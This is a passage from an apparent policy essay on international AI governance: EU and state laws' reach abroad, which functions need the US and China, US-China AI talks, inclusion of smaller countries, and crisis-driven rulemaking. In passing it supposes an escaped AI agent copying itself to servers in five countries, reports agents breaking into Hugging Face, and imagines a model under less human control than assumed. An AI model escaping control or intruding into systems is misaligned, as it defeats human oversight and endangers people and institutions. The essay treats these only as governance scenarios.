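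The EU's AI rules seem to be having some influence abroad. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places special duties on "high-impact" AI, much like the EU's "high-risk" category, and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. It is harder to show that the EU's AI Act has changed how companies treat customers elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code of practice, but they had published safety frameworks before the code existed.

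A rule's effect abroad probably depends on which part of a developer's work it covers. A developer tests a model for dangerous abilities once, before release, so a European duty to test also protects a user in Peru. But a developer can easily show a chatbot's warning label only to Europeans. It can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and its licence for the Llama 4 models does not cover companies based in the EU.

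American state laws affect other countries mainly by making information public. Anyone in the world can read the framework that a developer publishes under California's law. The law also defines a catastrophe by the number of people hurt or the cost of the damage, and none of it has to happen in California. But these state laws are not secure, because in December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

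National laws therefore already partly harmonise rules without any international body, but whoever has the largest market or the most developers sets the terms. A small country such as Barbados benefits if the EU regulates strictly, but has no remedy if the EU later loosens its rules.

### How many countries each function needs

Some global tasks need only one capable country, while others need every country to take part, and AI involves both kinds. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett points out that one capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Smallpox eradication, by contrast, had to succeed everywhere, because the virus could have spread again from any country that failed to stop it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

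| Work | Without the United States and China | Between those two alone | What more countries add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Works, but with less evidence from developers | Possible, though others might distrust it | Evidence of effects in other places |
| Common test methods | Works for models that testers can obtain | Works | More languages and uses |
| Common danger thresholds | Binds few frontier developers | Covers most of them | Fewer places to avoid the rules |
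| Collecting incident reports | Works where victims report | Works for their own developers | Patterns that appear across countries |
| Verifying limits on training | Of little use | Can begin | Control of data centres elsewhere |
| Emergency action | Works on members' own servers | Covers many servers, but far from all | Someone to call wherever the danger is |

Assessment is the easiest function to run without the United States and China. The UN's panel published a report after the United States had voted against its membership. Test methods are the next easiest, since the network of AI institutes has worked without China from the start and also worked without the United States in July 2025.

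Limits on training depend most on the two countries. They have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI supercomputers, so a limit between them would cover most frontier training at first, but its coverage would soon shrink. The 29,000 chips needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations cost around $900 million at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, which a wealthy Gulf state or a large company could pay. The two countries could slow such a buyer by refusing to sell it chips, but they would eventually need to bring other countries in.

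The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good precedent for starting an agreement with two rival countries without leaving every decision to them. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty to the other countries at a disarmament conference in Geneva. Those countries changed the text considerably and added, among other things, a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament.

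Emergency action is more like eradicating smallpox. Suppose an escaped agent has copied itself to servers in five countries, and officials have to remove every copy. If each country has an independent 80 per cent chance of acting in time, the chance that all five succeed is only 33 per cent (0.8⁵). Raising each country's chance to 95 per cent raises the chance that all five succeed to 77 per cent. Training officials in the least prepared country may therefore do more for American safety than adding another team in Washington, which gives rich countries a self-interested reason to pay for that training.

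### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation calls this a "narrow" deal. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and their governments described the results differently.

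| Commitment | Who announced it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | The American government, in September | American announcement |
| Some "joint guardrails" | Trump, in November | Spoken, without details |
| AI should stay "always under human control" | The Chinese government, in November | China's account of the talks |
| Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, in November | Spoken; in no written statement released after the talks |

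The first November remark and China's account appear in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), and Bessent's is in Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

A spoken promise can bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister told a Danish diplomat that his government would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 an international court held Norway to it. But that promise was specific, and the minister had recorded it, whereas nobody could say what conduct would breach "joint guardrails". If both sides confirmed the agreement Bessent described, it would be important because it is wider than the one Joe Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024. Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment in their accounts of the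 meeting.

The earlier talks also show how easily this kind of dialogue can stop. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for what they called a first round on AI, and they issued no joint statement. The new channel needs a named office on each side, a list of events that require a call, and regular tests. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union put a similar requirement in a short, binding agreement that needed no agency. They agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

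The September channel is modest but useful, because the two governments can use it before they agree on anything else. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computer systems by accident, a quick call could keep Chinese officials from mistaking it for an attack. Other countries would benefit too, but they would have no right to know about the call.

### Countries without a seat

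In its 2024 final report, the UN AI Advisory Body looked at which countries took part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The seven G7 countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

The count covers declarations and working groups, so it doesn't measure how much influence a participant had. It also leaves out Chinese-led initiatives and predates the UN's Global Dialogue, which is open to every member state. Countries outside the seven initiatives are therefore less isolated today than the number 118 suggests, but they still have no part in many of the meetings where the countries with frontier developers write the first drafts.

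The moral argument for including them is that people exposed to a risk should have a say in whether others may take it. A farmer in Malawi cannot vote out the officials who supervise OpenAI or DeepSeek, but an engineered virus could reach the farmer's village. The philosopher Robert Goodin extended this idea in 2007 and concluded that nearly everyone might deserve a vote on nearly everything, because almost any decision could affect almost anyone. That is hard to put into practice, but a more modest version seems right for AI. People abroad have a stronger claim to receive the evidence, to be heard before a decision and to get help if things go wrong when the decision could do them more harm.

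Countries can take part without each having a veto. The Financial Stability Board has members from only 24 countries and the European Union, along with several international organisations, but about 70 other jurisdictions can comment on its work through its six regional groups. The Manchester Compact could use a similar arrangement. The African Union has a seat at the G20, though it has to represent 55 countries with different interests. Participation in such groups can also depend on politics. Trump, whose government chairs the G20 in 2026, announced in November 2025 that South Africa would not be invited to the summit in Miami.

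Wider participation also has a practical benefit, because a government that helped write a reporting procedure is more likely to respond promptly in an emergency. But adding another hundred delegations to negotiations over limits on training would probably slow the talks without bringing much more computing power under the limits. Those countries have a stronger claim to see the results and comment on a draft than to attend every session.

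### Whether only a crisis will produce global rules

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that ordinary diplomacy will get much further. They argue that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious. The United States has little reason to restrain its own industry, and neither great power can trust the other to limit military AI. A crisis might change this. They imagine AI failures that freeze financial markets, autonomous weapons that provoke a deadly response, or a model that turns out to be under much less human control than assumed.

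History supports part of the claim. Governments adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, and they created the Financial Stability Board during the financial crisis. But other disasters led to slow or weak responses. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disabled computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals, using a flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept secret. Governments did not respond by creating an international duty to disclose such flaws. The American government published its own rules for deciding when to reveal them, which other governments cannot enforce. After COVID-19 killed millions of people, governments did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and the United States had left the negotiations by then.

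Governments have also acted without a disaster. In 1959 they agreed to keep weapons out of Antarctica, and in 2025 they set up the UN's scientific panel on AI. The claim that they act only after a disaster is therefore too strong for assessment and common tests, which require little sacrifice from anyone. It is much more convincing for binding limits on developers, which no government with a frontier AI industry has yet accepted.

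Agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and within about ten weeks the Security Council had met, 20 countries had signed the Call for Control and the United States had announced the incident channel with China. None of these steps created a binding duty. When an attack that seemed to involve AI tools hit Britain's welfare ministry, the prime minister responded nationally, ordering an investigation and a review of every department's defences. So far, a frightening accident that kills nobody seems to produce meetings and modest agreements. Perhaps a worse one would produce more, but no sensible policy can depend on that. The worst accidents might leave nobody able to respond, and a serious attack could convince each great power that it needs more AI and less cooperation, especially if one blamed the other.

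*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* is most useful on how to prepare. Its recommendations include drafting agreements in advance and leaving disputes over enforcement and cost until governments are ready to approve them. Existing bodies could also prepare. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. Britain's standards for the G20 could also serve as preparation, even if Washington rejects them at first.

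Chernobyl is the best evidence for this advice. The notification convention took only five months partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents across borders in 1985, a year before the explosion. The guidelines were voluntary, and the Soviet government did not follow them when the reactor exploded, but they gave diplomats much of the content for a treaty once governments wanted one.
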